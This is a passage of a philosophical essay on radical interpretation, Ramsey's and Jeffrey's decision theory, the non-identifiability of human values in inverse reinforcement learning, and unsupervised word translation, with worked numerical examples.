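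Weatherson replies that the numerical interpretation fails to make sense of what people do. O'Leary says, "The beer is in the fridge," and Daniels, who wants a beer, walks to the fridge. This makes sense if Daniels has learned where the beer is, but not if O'Leary has told him something about numbers. Weatherson once left Lower Manhattan with his family, including an infant, after the mayor announced an evacuation before a hurricane. It would be hard to explain why he went to so much trouble if the mayor's announcement had been about arithmetic.

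This reply is convincing for anyone who, like Lewis, works out beliefs before meanings. Davidson's interpreter could also reject the numerical reading, because O'Leary would stop accepting his sentence if someone drank the beer, even though the numbers would stay the same. Williams directed his objection at global descriptivism and left open whether it also affects Lewis's account of language as a set of conventions. However, Weatherson's reply relies on our already having beliefs about beer. We still need to know why Daniels believes there is beer in the fridge, rather than that there is something that will be beer only until 2100.

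### Money

The word "money" seems to refer to something very unnatural. Coins, banknotes, cowrie shells and bank balances have almost nothing physical in common. Lewis could answer that a word can have an unnatural meaning if its use requires one, as "grue" does. Suppose all the coins in a town are silver. Being silver is much more natural than being money, but "silver" is a poor interpretation of the townspeople's word "money", because they don't call silver spoons money and would use the word for copper coins if everyone began to accept them.

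It is harder to explain why "money" doesn't mean "money until 2100 and seashells afterwards". Both meanings would have enormous definitions in physical terms, so nobody could write them out and compare them. A better explanation is that we can learn about money from experience. Someone who has seen shopkeepers accept banknotes every day has good reason to expect them to do so tomorrow, but no reason to expect them to switch to seashells in 2100.

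This explanation relies on Weatherson's kind of naturalness, which he allows might depend partly on how humans generalise. If it does, the structure of the world alone would not favour the ordinary meaning, and an interpreter from another planet might reasonably choose a different one. But Weatherson also argues that everyone needs some preference of this kind. Without one, the emeralds we have seen would give us as much reason to expect the next one to be blue as green. An interpreter who expects it to be green already has such a preference, and to interpret "green" she only has to assume that the speaker shares it.

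## Can people's choices reveal belief, desire and meaning together?

In Davidson's early papers, the interpreter works from the sentences people accept. Lewis complained that this made too little use of how people act. Davidson had run experiments on choice in the 1950s, and in a 1978 lecture he proposed a way to work out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings all at once from a single kind of preference.

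### An umbrella and a coin

A woman takes an umbrella to work. She may think it will probably rain, or she may think rain is unlikely but hate arriving wet. Suppose the nuisance of carrying the umbrella is 1 unit, and we measure the unpleasantness of getting wet on the same scale. She should take the umbrella if the probability of rain multiplied by the unpleasantness of getting wet is more than 1. A probability of 0.5 and an unpleasantness of 4 give 2, but so do a probability of 0.1 and an unpleasantness of 20. If we knew how much she minded getting wet, we could infer something from her choices about how likely she thought rain was, and vice versa. But we know neither, so her choice presents the same problem as a speaker's acceptance of a sentence.

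The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey solved this problem in "Truth and Probability", which he wrote in 1926. He began by looking for a proposition that the person doesn't care about in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. He called such propositions ethically neutral. Suppose Nell would rather have a bicycle than a book, and we offer her two gambles:

- a bicycle if the coin lands heads, a book if it lands tails
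- a book if the coin lands heads, a bicycle if it lands tails

She would choose the first gamble if she thought heads was more likely, and the second if she thought tails was more likely. If she is indifferent between them, she must think heads has a probability of one half. We can discover this without knowing how much more she wants the bicycle than the book.

The coin can then be used to measure her desires. MacBride and Marion (2023), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, set out the algebra. Suppose she is indifferent between "*A* if heads, *D* if tails" and "*B* if heads, *C* if tails". Since each side of the coin has the same probability, the probabilities cancel out:

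*u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), so u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D)*

Here *u* is how much she values each outcome. If she is indifferent between "a bicycle if heads, a book if tails" and getting a radio either way, the radio's value is halfway between the other two. If we set the book at 0 and the bicycle at 100, the radio is at 50. A lamp halfway between the book and the radio is then at 25.

We can use these values to measure her other beliefs. Suppose she would be equally happy with the lamp or with "a bicycle if the mayor is re-elected, a book if not". The gamble is worth 100 times the probability she gives to re-election, and the lamp is worth 25 to her, so she must think the probability is a quarter.

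This last step goes wrong if she cares who becomes mayor, because a bicycle under a mayor she dislikes may be worth less to her. Ramsey dealt with this by treating each outcome as a complete way the world might be, including the election result. Philosophers have also questioned his use of ethically neutral propositions. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, calls Ramsey's theorem "somewhat incomplete" and offers a new one that does not rely on them.

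Ramsey also had to assume that a person's preferences are consistent. If Nell prefers the bicycle to the radio and the radio to the book, she must prefer the bicycle to the book. People whose choices break such rules can lose money whatever happens. Someone who pays 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, is certain to lose 20p.

### Dice marked with nonsense

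Davidson, the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel tried Ramsey's method on students and published the results in *Decision Making* (1957). They first needed an event the students considered exactly as likely as not. Coins were unsuitable because students tended to favour one side, so the experimenters had dice made with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. The students then chose between gambles for small amounts of money. The choices of 15 of the 19 students fitted a consistent scale of how much they valued each amount.

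In "Psychology as Philosophy" (1974), Davidson described another experiment, in which people made the same set of choices in session after session without learning the results. At first, some of them chose *A* over *B*, *B* over *C* and *C* over *A*. After six sessions they were almost perfectly consistent, although nobody had corrected or rewarded them. Davidson concluded that a theory like Ramsey's, which treats preferences as fixed, could not predict choices accurately, because making a choice changes later ones.

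Davidson also found that almost no inconsistencies remained if he took each person's real preference to be the option they chose most often over all the sessions. He could not devise a formal theory to explain this, and he gave up experimental psychology. But he thought the result showed how easily an experimenter can find a rational pattern in people's choices by treating the exceptions as slips.

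Looking back in 2001, Davidson wrote that tests of decision theory rarely find perfect consistency but also find few absurd departures from it. For instance, people seldom risk their lives for a small reward. He was more concerned about an assumption experimenters made before collecting any data. In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) points out that someone in such an experiment is really choosing between sentences that describe the options. The experimenter assumes that they both understand those sentences in the same way, which a radical interpreter can't do.

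### Wanting a sentence to be true

Davidson had also come to think that a radical interpreter needs to know more than which sentences a speaker accepts. To interpret a sentence about something she can't observe, she has to know what the speaker counts as evidence for it. If one sentence means "There is a patter on the roof" and another means "It is raining", then becoming more confident of the first should usually make the speaker more confident of the second. Yes-or-no answers don't show this, so she needs to know the speaker's degrees of belief. Ramsey showed how to measure them, but only for someone whose language we already understand.

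Davidson therefore looked for evidence that did not require understanding the language or measuring belief first. He chose a speaker's preference for one sentence to be true rather than another. The interpreter might discover that the herdsman would rather "Zeb" were true than "Tolk" without knowing what either sentence means. In *The structure and content of truth*, Davidson (1990) admits that this preference is still a state of mind. But because it is a relation between a person and two sentences, the interpreter can identify it without knowing the content of any of the herdsman's thoughts.

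Ramsey's gambles would not help her, because she can't offer the herdsman a goat if a coin lands heads until she speaks his language. Davidson turned instead to *The Logic of Decision* (1965), in which Richard Jeffrey had developed a version of decision theory without gambles. In this theory, the desirability of a proposition is roughly how welcome the news would be that it is true. If *X* and *Y* can't both be true, and at least one has a probability above zero, then:

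*des(X or Y) = [P(X) des(X) + P(Y) des(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]*

For example, suppose a farmer is waiting for his only pregnant ewe to give birth. He thinks there is a 0.3 probability of one lamb, which would have a desirability of 2, and a 0.1 probability of twins, which would have a desirability of 6. The news that there will be one lamb or twins has a desirability of (0.6 + 0.6) / 0.4 = 3. This is closer to 2 than to 6 because he thinks one lamb is more likely than twins.

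A tautology such as "*X* or not-*X*" is no news at all, so Jeffrey gave it a desirability of zero. If we put not-*X* in place of *Y*, the formula becomes:

*P(X) / P(not-X) = −des(not-X) / des(X)*

If des(*X*) = 3 and des(not-*X*) = −1, then *X* is a third as likely as not-*X*, so P(*X*) = 1/4. This makes sense because the less likely someone thinks *X* is, the less disappointed he will be to learn that it is false.

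### Finding "not both"

The interpreter has to know which of the herdsman's words mean "not" and "or" before she can use Jeffrey's formula on sentences she can't yet interpret. Davidson thought she could work this out from the herdsman's preferences. The formula implies that *X* and not-*X* cannot both be better than a tautology, or both be worse, so she can look for this pattern in what he prefers.

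She looks for a single expression meaning "not both", which logicians call the Sheffer stroke, because "not", "and" and "or" can all be defined with it. Suppose she suspects that "ket" has this meaning. Then "*p* ket *p*" should mean "not *p*", and "*q* ket (*q* ket *q*)" should be a tautology, since *q* and not-*q* can't both be true. In a slightly simplified form, Davidson's test has two parts:

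1. If the herdsman prefers *p* to "*q* ket (*q* ket *q*)", then he does not prefer "*p* ket *p*" to it. If he prefers "*q* ket (*q* ket *q*)" to *p*, then he does not prefer it to "*p* ket *p*".
2. He does not find "*p* ket *p*" equally desirable for every *p*.

| If "ket" means | "*p* ket *p*" means | "*q* ket (*q* ket *q*)" means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| not both | not *p* | a tautology | passes |
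| and | *p* | *q* | fails part 1 if he prefers any sentence to another |
| if … then | a tautology | a tautology | fails part 2 |
| neither … nor | not *p* | a contradiction | passes, but should not |

The last row is Rabinowicz's objection in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*. Jeffrey's theory gives contradictions no desirability value, so if "ket" meant "neither … nor", part 1 would have nothing to apply to. Rabinowicz fixes this by also requiring that some sentence be at least as desirable as "*q* ket (*q* ket *q*)", which ensures that the compound sentence has a place in the herdsman's preferences.

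This was Davidson's third attempt at a test. The first relied on the principle that anyone who prefers *X* to *Y* also prefers not-*Y* to not-*X*. But if *X* has a desirability of 3 and its negation −1, while *Y* has 2 and its negation −2, a person will prefer *X* to *Y* and also not-*X* to not-*Y*.

In the second attempt, Davidson assumed that the desirability of "*X* or *Y* but not both" would always lie between those of *X* and *Y*. The Swedish logician Stig Kanger showed him in 1979 that this is false. Rabinowicz gives an example with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 2 and 3. "I get 0 or 2" has a desirability of 1, and "I get 0 or 3" has one of 1.5. If exactly one of these sentences is true, I get 2 or 3, so "one or the other but not both" has a desirability of 2.5.

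Rabinowicz also notes that "ket" might mean something like "it is improbable that both", which Davidson never considered. The interpreter could rule this out if she also knew which sentences the herdsman held true or false, but Davidson wanted to use only preferences. Without that extra evidence, she can assume that "ket" means "not both" and see whether the rest of the herdsman's preferences then make sense.

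### From preferences to rain

Once the interpreter can recognise "not", she can compare degrees of belief. Suppose the herdsman finds two sentences equally desirable and prefers both to a tautology. If he also finds their negations equally desirable, he must think the two sentences are equally probable. If he prefers the negation of the first to the negation of the second, he must think the first is less probable. With enough comparisons like these, she can assign numbers to the probability and desirability of every sentence.

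She still doesn't know what any ordinary sentence means. To find out, she looks at how the herdsman's degrees of belief change with his surroundings. Suppose she gets these figures for "Zeb":

| Sky | des("Zeb") | des(not "Zeb") | P("Zeb") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3 | −1 | 1/4 |
| Dark clouds | 1 | −3 | 3/4 |

In both cases he would much rather "Zeb" were true than false, and the difference is 4. When clouds gather, he becomes more confident that it is true, so the interpreter might guess that it means "It will rain". She can test this by checking whether he also becomes more confident of sentences that she thinks are about full streams or wet ground. As before, she identifies his words for "every", "some" and "is identical to" from patterns among the sentences he believes. She interprets his more theoretical words by looking at what he counts as evidence.

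### The optimist and the pessimist

The figures in the table are not the only ones that fit the herdsman's preferences. The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out exactly how much freedom remains. If we keep tautologies at zero and leave aside the choice of unit for desirability, we can choose a number *c* and replace the original figures with these:

*new P(X) = P(X) × (1 + c des(X))*

*new des(X) = des(X) / (1 + c des(X))*

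The only condition is that 1 + *c* des(*X*) must be positive for every sentence. The new figures put all the sentences in the same order of preference and still obey Jeffrey's formula. If *c* = 0.2, the figures for "Zeb" under a clear sky change as follows:

| | Original desirability | Original probability | New desirability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Zeb" | 3 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 0.40 |
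| not "Zeb" | −1 | 0.75 | −1.25 | 0.60 |

On the new figures, the herdsman is more optimistic about rain but would be less pleased by it. If the desirabilities of all his sentences range from −2 to 4, *c* can be anywhere between −1/4 and 1/2, and the probability of "Zeb" anywhere between about 0.06 and 0.63. The probabilities are fixed only if there is no limit to how good or bad things could be for him, because *c* must then be zero.

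Even the order of his probabilities can change. Suppose another sentence, "Tolk", has a desirability of −1 and a probability of 0.3. With *c* = 0.2, its probability falls to 0.24. He thinks "Tolk" is more likely than "Zeb" on the original figures, but less likely on the new ones.

Davidson considered this freedom appropriate and compared it to the indeterminacy of interpretation. But it is harder to accept than the freedom to choose between Celsius and Fahrenheit, because we normally think there is a fact about which of two things a person considers more likely, and often we can find out by asking. The interpreter could rule out many values of *c* if she could tell which of two sentences the herdsman was more confident of, but this would be a second kind of evidence.

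In *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, Gross (2012) suggests that experiments on how the mind and brain process language could challenge Davidson's view that meaning is public, because they provide evidence that neither the interpreter nor the speaker can readily observe. Similar experiments might distinguish an optimist from a pessimist with the same preferences.

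### Preferences over every sentence

The interpreter can measure probabilities in this way only if the herdsman has preferences about every sentence of his language, including those he has never heard. These preferences must also obey Jeffrey's rules and stay the same while she investigates them. But Davidson's own experiments had shown that choices can change just because people keep making them.

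Jeffrey's rules are also controversial. One implies that if *A* and *B* can't both be true and you prefer *A* to *B*, then "*A* or *B*" can't be worse than both. Rabinowicz describes someone who prefers a certain million dollars to a 90 per cent chance of five million. If the two are equally likely, "one or the other" gives a 50 per cent chance of one million, a 45 per cent chance of five million and a 5 per cent chance of nothing. This person may think that if he has to risk getting nothing, he might as well have the 90 per cent chance of five million. He would then prefer both *A* and *B* to "*A* or *B*", which breaks the rule, although his reasoning is easy to understand.

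Rabinowicz's most serious objection is that no language has enough sentences. Bolker and Jeffrey's theorem assumes that for every consistent proposition there is a stronger consistent one. It also assumes that for any set of propositions, even an infinite one, some proposition is exactly as strong as all of them together. In a language with infinitely many simple sentences, we could form a set by taking each simple sentence or its negation. A single sentence as strong as this whole set would settle every question the language can express, so no consistent sentence could be stronger. The two assumptions therefore conflict when applied to sentences, and they can both hold for propositions only if there are more propositions than any language has sentences.

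Rabinowicz concludes that Davidson's project is "doomed from the start", though he allows that an approximate version might work if someone proved a suitable theorem. This verdict is too strong without further argument. The objection shows that the theorem doesn't guarantee that the herdsman's preferences will yield probabilities and desirabilities, but they still might. Davidson, who already accepted some indeterminacy, could make do with approximate figures. But he never discussed the problem in the papers where he relied on the theorem.

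### What happened to charity?

Davidson's interpreter can measure how strongly the herdsman believes that "Zeb" is true before she knows what it means, but she still needs the principle of charity to interpret it. "Zeb" could mean "The ancestors will dance", if the herdsman believes that they usually dance when the sky is dark and he wants them to. This interpretation fits all the figures in the table. To conclude that he is talking about rain, she has to assume that he draws roughly the same conclusions from dark clouds as she does. His preferences also can't help her choose between the ordinary interpretation of his words and a permuted one, because both give every sentence the same truth conditions.

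She relies on charity even earlier, when she looks for "not both". She can't check whether the herdsman's preferences obey Jeffrey's rules until she knows which words mean "not" and "or", and she finds those words by assuming that his preferences obey the rules. So the principle of coherence has become part of the axioms. This is some improvement, because the assumption can now fail. If his preferences were random, she would probably either find no expression that passed the test for "not both" or find one and then be unable to make sense of anything else.

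However, the axioms are much stricter than Davidson's original requirement that a speaker be mostly coherent. People who get the Linda question wrong may well meet that requirement, but no assignment of probabilities fits what they say. The interpreter therefore could not apply the method to them without first explaining away some of their judgments.

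## Is inferring values from behaviour the same problem?

Ramsey could measure what Nell wanted because he assumed that her choices were consistent. Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to do the same for people whose choices aren't. They want machines to do what people want, but this is often hard to write down, so some try to infer it from behaviour, which they call inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives numerical rewards and learns to act to get more of them. In the inverse version, it searches for a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. A reward function is a rule that gives the value of each action in each situation.

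Inferring values from behaviour can work well on a large scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model of travellers' preferences that researchers estimated from 110 million Google Maps trips. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

Such methods usually assume that people choose the best action, or at least choose better actions more often. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that these assumptions are well known to be wrong in most applications. For example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. A program that assumed she had planned well might infer that she likes losing sleep and missing deadlines. To correct this, it would need to model both her planning errors and what she wants.

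### Leo and his phone

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could work out both at once. They call whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour a planner. It includes all of the person's reasoning, good and bad. If *R* is the reward function, *p* is the planner and *π* is what the person does in every situation, then:

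*p(R) = π*

The observer knows *π* and has to find both *p* and *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann made this as easy as they could by assuming the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

Suppose Leo's phone is beside his bed on some nights and in the kitchen on others, and each night he can either read the news on it or go to sleep. He always reads when the phone is by the bed and always sleeps when it is in the kitchen. The table gives five explanations of this behaviour. The numbers are rewards, on a scale from −1 to 1.

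| Explanation | By the bed: read | By the bed: sleep | In the kitchen: read | In the kitchen: sleep | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wants to sleep but gives in to temptation | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | Picks the worst action if the phone is by the bed, otherwise the best |
| He wants to read but is too lazy to fetch the phone | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | Picks the best action if the phone is by the bed, otherwise the worst |
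| He wants nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Reads if the phone is by the bed, otherwise sleeps, whatever the rewards |
| He wants exactly what he does | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Always picks the best action |
| He hates exactly what he does | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Always picks the worst action |

All five fit his behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function can fit any behaviour. The proof is that, for any reward function *R* and policy *π*, there is a planner that ignores *R* and always produces *π*. So Leo might even want to read only when the phone is in the kitchen, though he never does.

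Watching Leo for more nights would not help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves this in a more general form. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same observations but call for different actions from a helper. If the helper hides Leo's phone with probability *q*, it acts correctly with probability *q* in the world where he is tempted and 1 − *q* in the world where he is lazy. At least one of these probabilities is no more than a half, however much data the helper has.

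We can also calculate how much a mistake could lose. Suppose a program decides for ten nights whether Leo reads or sleeps. If he wants to sleep, each night of sleep is worth 1 and each night of reading is worth 0. If he wants to read, the values are reversed. A program that chooses sleep on *k* nights scores *k* in the first case and 10 − *k* in the second. The best possible score in either case is 10, so the program's regret, the amount by which it falls short of that score, is 10 − *k* or *k*. One of these must be at least 5. A program that chose sleep every night could lose all 10.

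Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved the general result in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). If any reward function is possible, then whatever an agent does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the greatest regret that any behaviour could produce. Their proof also pairs each reward function with its reverse, so whatever the agent gains under one, it loses under the other. They were studying faulty reward signals, such as the signal a robot gets when it stands in the shower and water short-circuits its sensor. Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out that an agent that doesn't know what a person wants is in the same position.

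### Can we choose the simplest explanation?

When several explanations fit the evidence, people often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that produces them both. They proved that the last three explanations in the table, which they call degenerate, are always close to the simplest possible. The proof has three steps:

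1. Take the simplest planner and reward function that fit the behaviour. Applying one to the other gives the behaviour and needs only a short extra instruction.
2. Given the behaviour, another short instruction produces each degenerate explanation. For instance, "Give a reward of 1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else, then pick the highest reward."
3. So each degenerate explanation is only slightly longer than the simplest one.

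For example, if the simplest explanation of everything a person does took a million symbols and the extra instructions took 200, no degenerate explanation would need more than 1,000,200.

They also showed that any explanation has an opposite that is about as simple. Let −*p* be the planner that does whatever *p* would do if the rewards had the opposite signs. Then:

*(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π*

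This turns the story about Leo's temptation into the story about his laziness. The same two minus signs turn the correct account of what a person wants into one in which they want the opposite. A program that accepted the reversed account would always work against the person.

These results assume a programming language that can express such operations briefly. We could design a language that expressed the correct explanation as a single symbol, just as speakers who grew up with "grue" could treat it as a basic word. Armstrong and Mindermann say that measuring a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't remove it either, because each degenerate explanation makes one of the two trivial.

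However, two explanations that are "about as simple" can still differ greatly in probability. When simplicity is turned into probability in the usual way, each extra binary digit halves an explanation's initial probability, so an explanation 20 digits longer starts out about a million times less likely. The proof shows only that the difference in length is small, so Occam's razor could still strongly favour one explanation over its opposite. But it is hard to see why it would favour the correct one. A language with a shorter word for "best" than for "worst" would favour planners that pick the best action, but only because someone designed it that way. It wouldn't help with Leo, since the descriptions of the tempted planner and the lazy one both contain each word once.

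### Is the correct explanation more complicated?

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the correct explanation is more complicated than the degenerate ones. Their proofs don't show this, and they describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative.

They argue that an accurate account of human biases would need a huge number of exact quantities. For example, people change how much they will pay for things after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. So any account of someone's mistakes includes many judgements that the person's behaviour doesn't settle. Philosophers and economists have also tried for a long time to find a simple way to derive people's preferences from what they do,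 and nobody has succeeded.

One could object that these arguments show only that the correct explanation is complicated. People's behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest description of it might be what they want and how they go wrong. If so, the degenerate explanations would have to contain that description and would be slightly longer than the correct one.

The argument may also prove too much. Someone could claim that the universe began with nothing and its only law is a list of everything that happened afterwards. This "law" would be only slightly longer than the shortest description of the universe's history, but physicists don't conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws.

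Armstrong and Mindermann's best reply is that a correct explanation shows how large a mistake each action is. The degenerate explanations do this trivially. Leo makes no mistakes if he wants nothing or wants exactly what he does, and he always makes the worst possible choice if he hates what he does. If there is no simple way to work out the size of people's real mistakes from their behaviour, the correct explanation must be longer than these. It seems plausible that there is no simple way, but nobody has proved it. Even if there is one, we would still need a reason to reject the explanation with both signs reversed.

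### Reversing a whole language

We can also reverse two things at once in a theory of someone's language, though Armstrong and Mindermann do not discuss radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter could suppose that the herdsman is always wrong and that each of his sentences means the opposite of what she had thought. This reversed theory fits every simple sentence he accepts or rejects, and it requires only one extra rule.

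"Not" keeps its meaning, but his word for "or" has to mean "and", because the right-hand side of the table swaps "true" and "false" everywhere.

| *A* | *B* | *A* or *B* | *A* reversed | *B* reversed | The compound reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | false | false |
| true | false | true | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | true | false | false |
| false | false | false | true | true | true |

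On the right, the compound is true only when both parts are true, which is how "and" works. This is why the reversed theory attributes contradictory beliefs to him. The reversed theory also makes his reasoning look invalid. On the original theory, he sees that something is a goat and concludes that it is a goat or black. On the reversed theory, he believes that it is not a goat and concludes that it is neither a goat nor black, which doesn't follow.

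The principle of coherence excludes the reversed theory, but only because the interpreter assumes that principle. Without it, she could say that the herdsman's reasoning is reversed too. Good reasoning never leads from true beliefs to a false conclusion, while reversed reasoning never leads from premises that are all false to a true conclusion. Reversed reasoning is just as regular as good reasoning, and it resembles a planner that always picks the worst action.

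He milks animals that, according to the reversed theory, he believes are not goats. This counts against the theory only if he generally acts to get what he wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that his behaviour can't establish that either.

The other degenerate explanations also have counterparts in language. Saying that Leo wants nothing is like saying that the herdsman's words mean nothing and he says yes and no out of habit. Saying that Leo wants to do exactly what he does is like stretching the meaning of "mip" to include distant boulders at dusk, so that the herdsman is never wrong.

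This last comparison shows why it isn't enough to assume that people are as rational as possible. On that assumption, Leo wants to read whenever he reads and to sleep whenever he sleeps, and nobody gives in to temptation. As with the herdsman, the observer needs a view about which mistakes people are likely to make.

### What is different about values?

An interpreter can walk up to the boulder and see that it isn't a goat, but no instrument directly shows how much Leo values sleep. We could measure how tired he is or record his brain activity, but someone would still have to decide which measurements show what he wants. This difference is real, but checking the boulder tells the interpreter only about the boulder. To learn what the herdsman believes about it, she still has to assume that people who stand next to boulders usually recognise them.

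Sometimes we know what people are trying to achieve. Rawat and Rust give chess as an example of a known reward, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. If a player loses her queen for nothing, we can infer that she overlooked something. But even this inference assumes that she wants to win, and a father playing his young daughter may not.

Language also has a structure that the reward functions in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem need not have. Because the herdsman uses the same words in many sentences and builds longer sentences out of shorter ones, even a weak assumption about his reasoning constrains what his words can mean. Once the interpreter assumes that he avoids contradictions, his word for "or" is enough to exclude the reversed theory, even if she knows nothing about goats. The theorem allows a reward function to give any value to any action in any situation, so we can't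 infer what Leo wants on one night from what he wants on another. We could assume that his wants are more regular, but this would be a further assumption about him.

A program that asks Leo what he wants still faces the interpreter's problem. If he says, "I wish I slept more," this seems to favour the story about temptation, but to use the remark as evidence, the program has to work out what it means and whether he is sincere. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) argues that one of the simplest explanations treats everything people say and write as mere "speech acts", like a dishonest politician's speech. A program could therefore predict Leo's remark without treating it as information about his preferences.

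Armstrong hopes a few labelled examples of preferences and biases might be enough for a program to make sense of everything else people have written about them. But he also says some biases may resemble preferences too closely for the program to tell them apart from a few examples.

We would face the same problem if we looked inside someone's head. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even better. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it used her cards or Bob's behaviour to estimate her chances. But this works only if the parts of the program labelled "board" and "Bob's behaviour" stand for those things. A brain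 has no such labels, so we would first have to work out what its states represent.

### Learning biases and values together

Shared biases might still be learnable if the observer assumes something about them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated agents that moved around small grids where seven squares gave positive or negative rewards. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them, or tempted by small rewards nearby. Each type of agent also had a version that chose partly at random.

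A neural network learned how the agents planned and used this to infer their rewards. To score each method, the researchers had a perfect planner pursue the inferred rewards and measured what percentage of the maximum real reward it got.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume that agents plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assume that agents choose better actions more often | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards | 89.5% |
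| Learn the planner and rewards together, starting from near-perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The method in the last row learned almost nothing useful about what the agents wanted, but it predicted their actions better. For agents that planned perfectly, it correctly predicted 72 per cent of their actions in new grids, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from near-perfect planning. We would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because a wrong planner and a wrong reward function can together fit behaviour perfectly. A program can therefore get better at predicting what someone will do without having learned what they want.

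Shah and colleagues found that learning a bias was better than assuming the wrong one, but their neural network planned imprecisely. For agents that planned perfectly, an exact planner scored 98 per cent, while the learned ones scored about 87. The experiment also didn't involve people, whose biases may differ between tasks.

More recent work shows how much an observer can learn by assuming more about the planner. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses a model of how limited attention affects people's plans to estimate their particular biases from their behaviour, including in driving scenarios. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that people's behaviour determines their rewards, except for one kind of change, if they choose better actions more often according to a specific formula and the observer knows how their actions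 affect the world and how much they discount the future. Roughly, we could add five points whenever someone enters a room and subtract them when they leave, and their choices would stay the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to a wider range of settings, and adds that behaviour also doesn't determine the rewards in situations that never occur.

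The remaining freedom is much smaller than in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, and it does no harm as long as people's surroundings stay the same. But these results don't contradict the theorem, because they assume a known planner, while the theorem leaves the planner unknown.

*Choice via AI* (2026) studies agents that first interpret the options they face and then choose according to their preferences, so an observer has to infer both the interpretation and the preferences. With only a weak condition on how the agent interprets its options, the observer can't identify the agent's preferences from its choices. With a further condition, the observer can identify both. But the agents that meet this further condition are exactly those whose choices pass a standard economic test of consistency, so the method wouldn't apply to someone whose choices fail it.

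Other researchers have settled for less than the exact reward function. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims to find any reward function that would lead a player to respond to others in approximately the same way. Behaviour only partly determines an agent's picture of the world, so *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what the agent might do given all the pictures that remain possible.

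This resembles Davidson's view that meaning is whatever equally good theories of a language have in common. The approach is sensible for someone who only wants to predict what Leo will do, but it is not enough for a program that has to decide whether to leave his phone in the kitchen. The temptation and laziness explanations both predict that he will sleep if the program leaves the phone there, but they differ on whether he would want it to do so.

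## What do decipherment and translation without parallel texts show?

Since 2017, computer programs have learned to translate between languages without a dictionary, translated sentences or a bilingual speaker to correct them. These programs are the nearest thing we have to experiments on radical translation, because Quine's linguist is imaginary and human translators have nearly always had more help than she did.

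The linguist can see the rabbit when a speaker says "Gavagai", and she can ask him questions. The programs have only text, though far more of it than anyone could read in a lifetime.

### Matching two clouds of words

The method relies on words with similar meanings occurring in similar contexts. "Cat" and "dog" both turn up near "vet" and "fed", and "Thursday" usually doesn't. A program can read a lot of text in one language and give each word a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that words from similar contexts get similar numbers. If we treat the numbers as coordinates, the vocabulary forms a cloud of points.

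Clouds for different languages often have similar shapes. Suppose "cat" is 2 units from "dog" and 5 from "Thursday", and "dog" is 4 from "Thursday". In the Spanish cloud, "gato" is 2 from "perro" and 5 from "jueves", and "perro" is 4 from "jueves". We could pair the three Spanish words with the three English ones in six ways, but only one pairing matches all the distances. Someone who knew no Spanish could therefore work out that "gato" means "cat". If "cat" and "dog" were equally far from "Thursday", two pairings would fit.

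Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, did this for vocabularies of 200,000 words in four steps:

1. Make a separate cloud for each language from its own Wikipedia.
2. Rotate one cloud to lie on top of the other. One part of the program adjusts the rotation, while another part looks at single points and guesses which language each came from. The first part tries to make the second part's guesses fail.
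3. Find frequent words that are now each other's nearest neighbours and treat them as a provisional dictionary. Calculate the rotation that brings these pairs closest together, and repeat if necessary.
4. Translate each word as its nearest neighbour in the other language, after correcting for words that lie close to a great many others.

In the third step, if *X* holds the embeddings of the words in one language and *Y* holds those of their provisional partners, the program looks for:

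*the rotation W that makes ‖WX − Y‖ as small as possible*

This is a little like Davidson's procedure, since the program holds one guess steady while it improves another. Allowing only rotations and mirror images is a strong restriction. Each embedding had 300 numbers, so correctly placing 300 suitable words determines the positions of the other 199,700.

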